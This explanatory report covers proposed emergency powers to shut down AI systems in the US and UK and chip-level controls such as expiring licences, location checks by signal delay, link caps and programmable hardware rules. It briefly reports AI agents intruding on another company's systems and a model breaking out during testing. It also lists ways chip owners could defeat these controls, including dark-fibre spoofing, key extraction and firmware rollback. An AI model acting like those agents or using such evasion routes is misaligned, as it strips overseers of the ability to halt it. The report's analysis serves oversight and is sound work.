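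It is also unclear when the exclusion for testing stops applying. The incident that prompted the bill began during a test. The act defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably no longer covers a model that has broken out. But the act does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the exclusion still applied while time passed.

The act's revenue threshold excludes a company that earns $400 million from its models, however capable they are, and a laboratory that has built a powerful system but sells nothing. The act also exempts companies that operate a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Secretary could adjust the definitions by rule each year, but that is too slow for an emergency. Like the June letter, an order would not reach copies of openly downloadable models.

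Finally, the act has no rule for ending a shutdown. An order has no expiry date, and nobody has to review it once the petition has failed. In June, a similar lack of criteria helped keep Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

Records of the U.S. Congress list the act as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

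### A British clause with drills

In Britain, campaigners began with data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a new clause, NC12, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents signed it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it.

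*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of causing large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

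This test would sometimes allow earlier action than the American one. Something must already have gone wrong with a network, but the disaster need not have happened yet, and a belief on reasonable grounds is enough. The clause also covers attacks in which a person directs the AI. If criminals used a model to break into the systems that control the power grid, a British minister could act before the power failed, whereas under the American bill the government might have to wait until the damage reached $100 million.

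The British test would still require officials to know that an AI system was behind the attack and where it was running. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and a similar attack from a British data centre could have run just as long before officials met the test.

NC12 would have made its biggest difference in implementation. Operators of data centres used for AI would have had to:

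- install whatever equipment they needed to carry out a shutdown order
- set up secure channels through which the Secretary of State could reach them
- hold regular emergency exercises to check that an order would arrive and that staff could carry it out safely
- report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before starting up again

Failing to meet these requirements would have been a criminal offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing it or was about to, they could have closed the premises or turned the systems off themselves. The American act has no equivalent and relies on fines and lawsuits to make a company shut down its own systems.

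The preparation is the most valuable part of the clause, because ministers could probably already close a British data centre under the Civil Contingencies Act. Without secure channels or drills, though, they might spend the first hours finding out whom to call.

Most oversight would have come after an order was made. The Secretary of State would have had to lay a report before Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but the order would not have needed Parliament's approval and would have had no expiry date. The enforcement powers came with a right to apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. The clause does not expressly extend that right to the shutdown order itself, though a company could presumably have sought ordinary judicial review.

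NC12 would also have covered less than its supporters hoped. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that the clause would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the clause counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or providers of essential services, have access to it. A secret system still in training would not meet that definition. Operators of training sites would still have to prepare for a shutdown order, though the government could rarely give them one.

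The power also would not have existed when the bill became law. The clause said that regulations "may" create it, so a minister who disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026, along with many other proposed changes, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The clause did not become part of the bill.

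### Why the government refused

The idea returned in the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the same bill. Supporters described the power as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

Andy Burnham's government rejected a standing shutdown power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. According to the BBC's account, relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government's main reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere.

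Some people who worry a great deal about AI agreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said the decision was understandable because one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and infrastructure operators (reported in Slovenian in Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026)). The headline of an article by Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, is a blunter warning about superintelligences built in the United States.

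The power to close a data centre in Slough would not help if an American company lost control of a model in Virginia. But NC12 was mainly about data centres in Britain, including ones that attackers might be using to launch cyberattacks. The government can reach those machines, and shutting them down would end the attack or at least force the attackers to move. Miotti had already argued, in support of NC12, that a country that cannot shut down a threat on its own soil is not truly sovereign over AI.

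The Cabinet Office's reason would also be much weaker in the United States. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most of the leading models come from firms in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". An American standing power would reach many of the companies that a British one could not.

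*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a separate criticism, made some days before the refusal, that a switch would solve only half of the problem because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. In June, a decision in Washington cut off users around the world from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the more immediate risk for a British company may be a shutdown ordered abroad.

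### What the government proposed instead

Ministers were meanwhile seeking a different kind of cutoff. By late August, Baroness Lloyd of Effra had tabled amendments in the Lords on "vendor-related directions" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The amendments would let the Secretary of State order an operator of essential services to stop using another company's goods or services, or to disable them, if using them creates or could create a national security risk. The supplier could be anywhere in the world, and ministers could keep the order secret.

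The amendments do not mention AI, but their wording is wide enough to cover it. A minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect an American AI agent from its control systems. The agent would keep running in America but would no longer control the British grid. This is slightly at odds with the argument that blocking a model inside Britain does little. Presumably the difference is that ministers would be protecting particular networks, not trying to stop the AI itself.

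The vendor power could be used fairly quickly, because a risk that "could arise" is enough and the Secretary of State could skip consultation where national security required it. But ministers would first have to name in regulations the operators, or kinds of operator, that could receive such orders. Parliament would normally have to approve those regulations in advance. In an urgent case they could take effect immediately, but would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them. Leaving the regulations until an emergency would delay any order.

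In October the government turned to detection. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons on 12 October that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government was also considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, an amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, and detailed regulations would follow after consultation.

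Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a government clause from about the same time, perhaps the same one, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms wherever they are. If ministers use it, they might find dangers earlier than they would under any shutdown law. But they would still need another power, or a cooperative company, to act on them.

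The main part of the bill already does better on reporting than the American act. It would require data centres and other regulated operators to give first notice of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours.

In November a Lords committee said that the government "appears complacent" and that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needs (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Two days later the Commons business committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

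On 24 November the Commons was voting on the Lords' changes to the bill, normally the last stage before a bill becomes law. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records one division, in which MPs rejected an addition to one of those changes by 278 votes to 93. The government's October proposals did not include a power to shut down AI.

### Approval before release

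Several members of the US Congress want the government to intervene before a model reaches the public. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the default by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would make mandatory the kind of government check that OpenAI accepted for GPT-5.6. If the Act had been in force in June, the government would have argued with Anthropic about jailbreaks before hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and a delay would have disrupted far fewer people.

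A model approved for release in March may turn out in May to have an ability nobody looked for, and the government then needs a way to withdraw it quickly. Approval before release also does little about a system that causes trouble inside the company before the company applies for approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. The evaluators could speed up detection more than any reporting deadline, because they might see a worrying test result on the day it came in. That would cover much of what the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out by excluding tests. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which is more a way to prevent emergencies than to end them.

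The two approaches fit together fairly well. Evaluators or a licensing office could find a danger, and a standing emergency authority would let somebody act on it the same day. The weakness of the SAFE AI draft is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it early in 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary 90 days to write the first rules, but its power to issue orders does not appear to depend on those rules.

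The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. Any formally introduced will lapse on 3 January along with the AI Kill Switch Act, so their sponsors will probably have to start again in the new Congress.

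## How do chip licences that expire unless renewed work?

An expiring chip licence is a small digital file that the chip checks by itself, and the chip halts when the licence runs out. It is separate from the export licences that the US Commerce Department grants to companies. Expiring licences could stop chips that officials cannot find, or whose owner ignores a shutdown order and keeps inspectors out. The shutdown powers described so far do little about those chips, because somebody has to carry out the order.

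### Why a stop signal is not enough

An owner can block an ordinary stop signal by unplugging a cable or shielding the room. The government might not know, because a chip that stopped and a chip that never received the signal would both send nothing back. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a kill switch, tested in circuit code, that stops a chip on command, but only while a trusted monitor can still reach it.

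When a chip needs renewed approval to keep working, its owner needs the renewal message to get through, so cutting the link hurts only the owner. The method also works for chips without a permanent connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes chips that check their licences locally, while the owner fetches new licences whenever a connection or a physical delivery is available.

Stolen or smuggled chips might stop working without an emergency decision. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) noted that stolen chips would not run for long and that a smuggler would have to file false applications to keep smuggled ones working. To stop those chips, the government would only need to be careful about whom it licenses, and would not need to detect a dangerous project.

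### Inside a security block

The most detailed hardware design is the one that Petrie published in 2025. It puts thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, on each chip, and each block goes through the same steps independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number. The chip's owner sends this number to the authorizer, the body that decides whether the chip may run.
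3. If the authorizer approves, it signs a licence for that number with its private key, a secret that nobody else holds, and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block lets through.
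6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

The random number stops owners from using a licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches one that already has a licence is only about one in ten trillion trillion. The public key doesn't need to be secret, because it can check signatures but not make them. The owner, the network and the rest of the chip can therefore carry the messages without being trusted, since a licence altered on the way fails the check.

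Each block controls something small but necessary, such as some of the chip's addition operations or a switch that routes data. If a few of these parts stop, the chip's results come out wrong. Petrie argues that an attacker normally has to succeed only once to defeat computer security, but somebody trying to unlock one of these chips would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

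The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip.

The harder problems are in design and operation. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout, and a flaw in them could disable healthy chips. Every block also needs its own licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each and every licence were renewed weekly, the authorizer would sign about 16,500 licences a second, which a few ordinary servers could manage. But if one licence in a million went missing and was not resent, about 1 per cent of the chips would lose at least one block each week, so the software around the blocks would have to detect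 missing licences and request them again.

Operators of data centres that stay offline for security also worry that renewals could leak secrets. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal (about 160 kilobytes for a chip with the full 10,000 blocks). Random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a guard inspecting the outgoing file could not rule out that it contained stolen secrets.

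Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in one chip, so that no single flaw unlocks all of them. Some would replace the random number with a permanent counter, which would need about 2,000 bits of memory for daily licences over five years. Others would use no cryptography and check pieces of a long secret that the authorizer also holds, renewing monthly to avoid revealing the secret too quickly. If somebody bypassed the daily blocks, the monthly ones would still stop the chip within about a month.

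### The earlier firmware version

Petrie's 2024 design needs no new circuits because the licence check runs in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. A manufacturer could deliver the check as an update. The chip must already block firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, block a return to older versions, and have a small amount of memory that its owner cannot rewrite. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these conditions.

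| | Firmware (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the licence | one program | thousands of separate circuits |
| What the licence names | one chip, plus a serial number | one random number from one block |
| What uses up the allowance | clock cycles | operations |
| What prevents reuse | the chip rejects serial numbers it has already passed | each random number comes up only once |
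| After a power cut | the chip loses the rest of its current licence but can start the next stored one | the allowance returns to zero and every block needs a new licence |
| Chips already sold | an update could add it | impossible |

The sample licence in the 2024 paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Real licences might have to last longer, because the safest place to record used licences is memory that a chip can write only once. Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of bits of this memory to spare. If it could record 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposed sending a fresh random number with each request for approval, and the 2025 design adopted this approach.

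Firmware licences would also let an official target a cutoff more precisely than security blocks would. A firmware licence identifies a specific chip, so the authorizer can refuse to renew one customer's licences while renewing everyone else's. A random number from a security block does not show which chip produced it, so the authorizer would have to rely on who was asking and how many chips they were known to own, or build an identity into some of the blocks.

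The main attraction of the firmware version was speed. Petrie thought developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and have it running on both new chips and ones already sold within a year. The estimate for a more secure hardware version was two to four years. Because both versions could use the same licence file format, a licensing office could start with the firmware and keep its procedures when the more secure chips arrived.

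*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licensing more generally, as a combination of a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could track clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy use or data moving between chips, and tracking several of these would make tampering easier to spot. The throttle could stop the chip or only slow it down. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND design in which a chip without a licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

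Slowing chips to 1 per cent of their normal speed stops a large training run as effectively as switching them off. It works less well against a copied model that somebody is already running, since 10,000 chips at 1 per cent can still do the work of 100, and a finished model needs only a few. But harmless work can continue when chips are only slowed. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an NVIDIA chip and cut the speed of typical language-model calculations by up to 80 per cent by restricting its memory system. The slowdown settled within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. They argue that a complete shutdown is too drastic when nobody is sure how serious the threat is.

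### How long a refusal takes to bind

Refusing a licence takes effect only when the previous one runs out. Call the licence period L, meaning the time in which a chip running at full speed uses up one licence. Suppose that owners renew at the last moment and that renewal dates fall evenly across the period. When the authorizer starts refusing, some chips have just renewed and have nearly L left, while others are about to run out. The time remaining is equally likely to be anything between zero and L, so:

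average wait = L/2

longest wait = L

If owners also hold spare licences worth H of running time, the waits become H + L/2 and H + L.

In the earlier worked example, the government learned of the danger on day 5 and, with a pre-authorized power, decided on day 6. With weekly licences, the authorizer can refuse renewals that same day. Chips then stop on day 9.5 on average, and all have stopped by day 13.

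The pre-authorized shutdown order stopped chips on day 7, so an order is faster than waiting for licences to expire where officials know which building the chips are in and the owner cooperates. Expiring licences stop the chips that the order misses, which would otherwise keep running indefinitely. A government with both tools could stop the known chips on day 7 and the rest by day 13.

Officials could also stop the chips before their allowance runs out by briefly cutting the power at a site they can reach. With Petrie's security blocks, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so the chips would stay stopped for as long as the authorizer refused to renew it. Most data centres have batteries and generators, so officials would probably need to get inside to cut the power.

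The formula assumes that chips run at full speed. Petrie's security blocks count operations, not time, so a weekly licence would last two weeks on a chip running at half speed, though the chip would do no more work in total. The bigger problem is that each new licence adds to any unused allowance. A chip that renewed every week but worked only half the time would save up three and a half days' worth each week, and after a year it could run for six months without approval. The authorizer could prevent this by capping the allowance or checking use before renewing. In the firmware version, owners can store unused licence files, so Petrie suggested that regulators demand a signed report from the chip showing that it had used its old licences before issuing more.

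A data centre would probably renew all its chips in one batch, so if renewals were refused, the whole site would stop at once within the licence period. If renewals were staggered, a large training run would be disrupted well before the average chip stopped. With weekly licences, 1 per cent of the chips would stop within two hours and 14 per cent within a day, and operators would have to keep reorganising any run that depends on thousands of chips working in step.

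*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favours research on expiring licences but does not advocate a remote shutdown "at will". It presents licences as a form of control that chip owners can predict. Whether that distinction holds depends mostly on how long each licence lasts (L). A government cannot suddenly shut down a customer whose licence lasts three months, but refusing to renew a one-hour licence is very nearly a remote shutdown.

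### When renewals fail by accident

A chip stops if its licence isn't renewed, whether the authorizer refused or the connection failed. If the authorizer's servers fail for a day, the chips due for renewal that day stop just as they would in an emergency. The formula therefore applies to outages too, and an outage of length t, if t is shorter than L, stops a share t/L of the chips.

| Licence period | Average chip stops | Last chip stops | Chips stopped by a one-day outage |
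|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | day 6.5 | day 7 | all |
| 1 week | day 9.5 | day 13 | 14% |
| 30 days | day 21 | day 36 | 3% |
| 1 week, plus one spare licence | day 16.5 | day 20 | none |

*Stopping dates assume that the authorizer starts refusing on day 6.*

Owners can protect themselves against outages by renewing early. If every owner renews with three days left, no outage shorter than three days stops any chips. But every chip then has at least three days left when a real refusal begins, so the first and last chips both stop three days later than they otherwise would. Each extra day of protection against accidental outages therefore also gives a dangerous project an extra day to run.

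A government can reduce this trade-off by varying licence length by customer. It might give monthly licences to hospitals and universities, and weekly or daily ones to the few sites large enough to train a leading model, where a fast stop matters most and staff can keep a renewal system working. It can also prepare backup ways to deliver licences, and the faster these are, the shorter the licences can safely be. Petrie suggests satellite links and, as a last resort, carrying the files on storage devices.

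NVIDIA already runs a licensing system with this trade-off. It sells software that lets several virtual machines share one GPU, and each machine needs a licence from a server. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a machine that loses contact with the server keeps full performance for seven days by default, then slows down until it gets a licence again. A machine that starts without a licence drops to an idle level of performance after 20 minutes.

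Customers who run their own licence servers can link up to nine of them, so that another takes over automatically if one fails, and a disconnected machine can use a licence file stored locally. These precautions make accidental stops rare but also weaken the authoriser's control. The file that authorises a customer's own server is valid for three years, according to NVIDIA's user guide. If NVIDIA stopped issuing new ones, some customers could presumably carry on for most of that time. This delay matters little for collecting fees, but in an emergency it would make the chip's own licence period almost irrelevant, because the wait depends on the longest-lasting approval in the chain.

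### The same change in web security

Web security engineers have been moving from stop signals to expiring approvals for similar reasons. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file from a recognised issuer. If a thief steals the website's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but the browser has to find out that it was revoked. Browsers that cannot reach the issuer's revocation service have often accepted the certificate anyway. In *47-Day TLS Certificates*, Hicks describes revocation as unreliable at internet scale and explains that shorter lifetimes limit how long a stolen certificate stays useful.

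The CA/Browser Forum (2025), an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of new certificates from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). By the same reasoning as for chips, if revocation failed, a thief who stole a key at a random moment could use it for an average of 199 days under the 398-day limit and about 24 days under the 47-day limit.

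The change went through several drafts and was hotly debated (Davidson 2025, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*). Sectigo's *Understanding the Risk Scale* warns that organisations without automated renewal risk outages. Sectigo sells certificates, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the point is hard to dispute. A 47-day lifetime means renewing about eight times a year, and somebody doing it by hand will eventually forget.

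Hicks thinks a lesser-known part of the change, which shortens how long issuers can reuse an old check that a customer controls a web address, will matter more for many organisations. From March 2029 such a check will be valid for only 10 days, so nearly every renewal will need a new one. Staff who now confirm control by answering an email will have to let software do it.

Short chip licences would probably push the authorizer towards automation too. An official could review a monthly application from each large data centre, but not daily requests from all of them, so software would approve everyone on a list. That weakens the reversed default, because inaction then lets the project continue. The authorizer could keep some of the benefit by following the web's example and separating the two periods, with software renewing licences every day but only for customers that a person has reviewed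 in the past month.

Chip licences differ from web certificates in three ways. An expired certificate usually brings up a warning that a visitor can often click past, but a chip with an expired licence stops working. A website owner who falls out with one issuer can go to another, but a chip accepts only the keys that its manufacturer built in, so whoever holds those keys has far more power, which they could abuse. A lifetime of 47 days, which is ambitiously short for web certificates, would also be too long for an AI emergency. In the worked example, the last chip would stop on day 53.

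### What engineers have built by late 2026

Nobody has publicly demonstrated an AI chip with Petrie's security blocks. In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty proposals for governing AI through hardware and classed embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms. Petrie's 2024 firmware version, which was supposed to be possible within a year, still had no public deployment two years later. Ma and Forzani describe enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, and their throttling results come from a simulator.

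The tested hardware closest to an expiring licence was built for another purpose, to stop faulty or hacked software from giving an AI accelerator unapproved instructions (El-Hadedy, 2026, *WADJET*). It used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A separate board approved each job, typically one large matrix multiplication, by encrypting its full instructions together with a serial number. A gate in front of the accelerator checked the whole package, marked the approval as used and only then started the job. Over about 100 passes through a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. Each check added about ten microseconds.

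The test shows that single-use approvals, the core of Petrie's idea, can control a working accelerator without slowing it much. If the board approved jobs one at a time, a refusal would take effect almost immediately, once the current job finished. But the approving board has to be available all the time, and the gate is a single circuit, whereas Petrie wants thousands. El-Hadedy also assumes that the owner's trusted software controls the gate's key and reset, and does not address physical attacks. Under a government licence, the owner may be the opponent. Attackers with physical access to the chips are the main threat to every design of this kind because, as CNAS notes, commercial chip security is not usually built to withstand well-funded attackers.

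Commercial licensing has a mixed record. NVIDIA's expiring licences work in ordinary business use, which shows that customers will accept renewals. But software enforces them, so they don't show that a licence can withstand a hostile owner's attempts to bypass it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cited Intel On Demand, which charged customers to unlock features already in their processors, as a licensing system on the market. Intel has since been discontinuing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel archived its public code for the project in November 2025.

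Buyers have little reason to want a chip that needs someone else's permission to run, so chip companies have little reason to build one unless governments give them something in return. Petrie proposed in 2024 that the US government let companies sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. CNAS recommended a similar bargain, in which chips with approved security features would be exempt from future export restrictions. It also said regular renewals would benefit the government by forcing owners to keep updating their chips, which would allow remote fixes for new security flaws.

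## What can location checks and usage limits built into chips contribute?

Expiring licences can stop chips even when nobody knows where they are. Location checks instead show officials roughly where a chip is, so that an ordinary shutdown order can reach it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A government trying to shut down those chips would probably have sent its order to the Indian company, although the chips were in Russia.

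### Measuring distance by signal delay

The check needs a few servers at known addresses, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and returns the signature. The landmark checks which chip signed and measures how long the exchange took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, nothing travels faster, and the message had to go there and back, so:

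greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company has permission to run chips in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a valid reply from one of them after 4 milliseconds. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip must be within 600 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 km. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 150 km to the calculated maximum distance.

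A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply might be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a bad connection. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, because the chip has to lie inside all of their circles.

GPS would be more precise than signal delay, but an owner can feed a GPS receiver a false signal. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, signal delay is much harder to fake and still precise enough to enforce export controls.

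Tests support that, within limits. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a delay-based service that located internet addresses to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared measured delays to a rented GPU with its true location and 11 false data-centre locations around the world. The delays were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. One of the 169 measuring stations that replied reported an impossibly short delay because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers could discard that measurement only because its result conflicted with those from the other stations.

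*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary location check already exists for NVIDIA's H100. It also lists ways an owner can cheat: delaying replies to hide where a chip is, taking over a landmark, or using dark fibre (otherwise unused optical cable) to make a distant chip look close.

The dark-fibre trick works only if regulators use typical network delays to locate chips more precisely. Ordinary internet traffic takes winding routes, so a 4-millisecond reply usually comes from much nearer than 600 km, and a system that relies on typical delays can draw a smaller circle. But a straight private cable is faster than typical traffic, so a chip using one could be outside that circle and still reply in time. The 600 km circle avoids this problem because it depends only on the speed of light, which no cable can exceed.

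Other weaknesses are inside the chip. Somebody who extracted its secret key could put the key into another machine in Singapore, and that machine would then answer the location check in the chip's place. An owner might also reinstall older firmware that lacks the check. Scher and Thiergart think the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so a secure version of the check might need new chips.

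### What a location check speeds up

Locating a chip to within 100 km is enough to show that one in Singapore has not gone to China, but it is often too imprecise for a shutdown order. A circle with a 100 km radius has roughly the area of Belgium. Around Singapore, it includes Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, so the delay measurement alone would not show which of three governments had to act.

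Officials would therefore need a register of each chip's site and current holder, and would use the delay checks to test whether the entries are still true. Inspectors who rely on paper records and visits are easier to fool, since a dummy server might look real but cannot sign a landmark's random number. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, had staged dummy servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors after the real machines had gone to China.

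In the earlier worked example, an ordinary order took five days to reach the right companies and be obeyed. An up-to-date register could remove most of the searching from that time, but it would not make the stop itself faster. It might also speed up detection, because several thousand chips disappearing from their registered sites at about the same time could be the first sign of a hidden project.

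If a landmark contacts each chip once a month, the average entry in the register is about two weeks old, and an owner who moves a chip just after a check has nearly a month before anyone can notice. Daily checks would cost little more once the servers exist.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that location checks would miss smuggling during shipping, because chips can't respond while they are in crates. This matters less for an emergency cutoff, since a chip in a crate isn't computing anything. A chip running offline in a hidden building is a bigger problem. Its failure to respond gives officials a reason to investigate, but the chip keeps running unless missing a check has some consequence, such as the loss of its next licence.

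Knowing where a chip is also does little to identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or an intermediary with ties to China. This matters less for an emergency order than for export control, because the operator of the building can cut the power without knowing who the customer is. But an operator who could not tell which machines the dangerous project was renting would have to stop more of them.

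### Limits on what a chip can do

Usage limits restrict what a chip can do, wherever the chip is. Some could take effect without a new decision, but only in response to conditions that the chip can measure.

| Mechanism | What trips it | Could it act without a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | a reply too slow for the registered site, or no reply | no, somebody has to follow it up |
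| Link cap | too much traffic to chips outside a permitted group | yes, the limit is always on |
| Metering | a running total that reaches a quota | yes, if the chip stops at the quota and doesn't just report it |
| flexHEG | any rule that a secure processor can check | yes, though people write and change the rules |

A link cap targets large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. It keeps connections fast within a small group of chips but slows traffic to everything outside the group. Suppose a group of 256 chips could send out only 1 gigabyte a second in total, and the model had 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at two bytes each. Sharing one full round of adjustments would take 800 seconds, so communication alone would take about two and a half years in a run of 100,000 rounds.

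Engineers can partly get around this by letting each group train separately and combining the results less often. If the groups exchanged results once every 500 rounds, the communication in this example would take less than two days. Researchers have already trained models this way, usually with some loss of efficiency.

A link cap also wouldn't stop a copied model from running, because the copy needs only one small group of chips. Legitimate developers train large models too, so officials would have to exempt them, and an exempt laboratory could still lose control of its model. The cap is therefore useful mainly for keeping unapproved projects from training a leading model.

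Metering means counting the work a chip does. The EU's AI Act already sets a legal threshold based on such a count, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With 10,000 chips each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a project would reach that total in 29 days. But each chip would have done only 10²¹ operations, the same as a chip that had spent the month answering customers' questions at that speed, so a regulator could not tell from a single chip's meter which of the two it had been doing.

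To catch the training run, somebody would have to add up the counts from all the chips and know that the chips were working on the same job. If each chip instead stopped at 10²¹ operations until somebody approved more, busy chips everywhere would stop about once a month, so the limit would in effect be an expiring licence.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to solve this by making the rules programmable. A secure processor sits next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, and checks the chip's work against rules the parties have agreed on. One rule might require a signed approval before a chip can join a training run above a certain size. The parties could later change the rule without replacing the chip.

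Like any automatic cutoff, a flexHEG can respond only to something it can check, such as a missing signature or possibly an unusually large run. In an emergency, people would have to decide on a stricter rule and send it to the chips. Disconnected chips would not receive it, so the old rule would need an expiry date, as a licence does.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also describes a more private location check. The device contacts the landmarks, possibly without identifying itself, works out its own location, and reports only that it is in a permitted area. Better physical protection for its secret key would make that report more trustworthy than one from today's chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could enforce their rules remotely and trust that nobody had tampered with the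 chip. Until such chips exist, location checks are the more practical measure.

### The Chip Security Act

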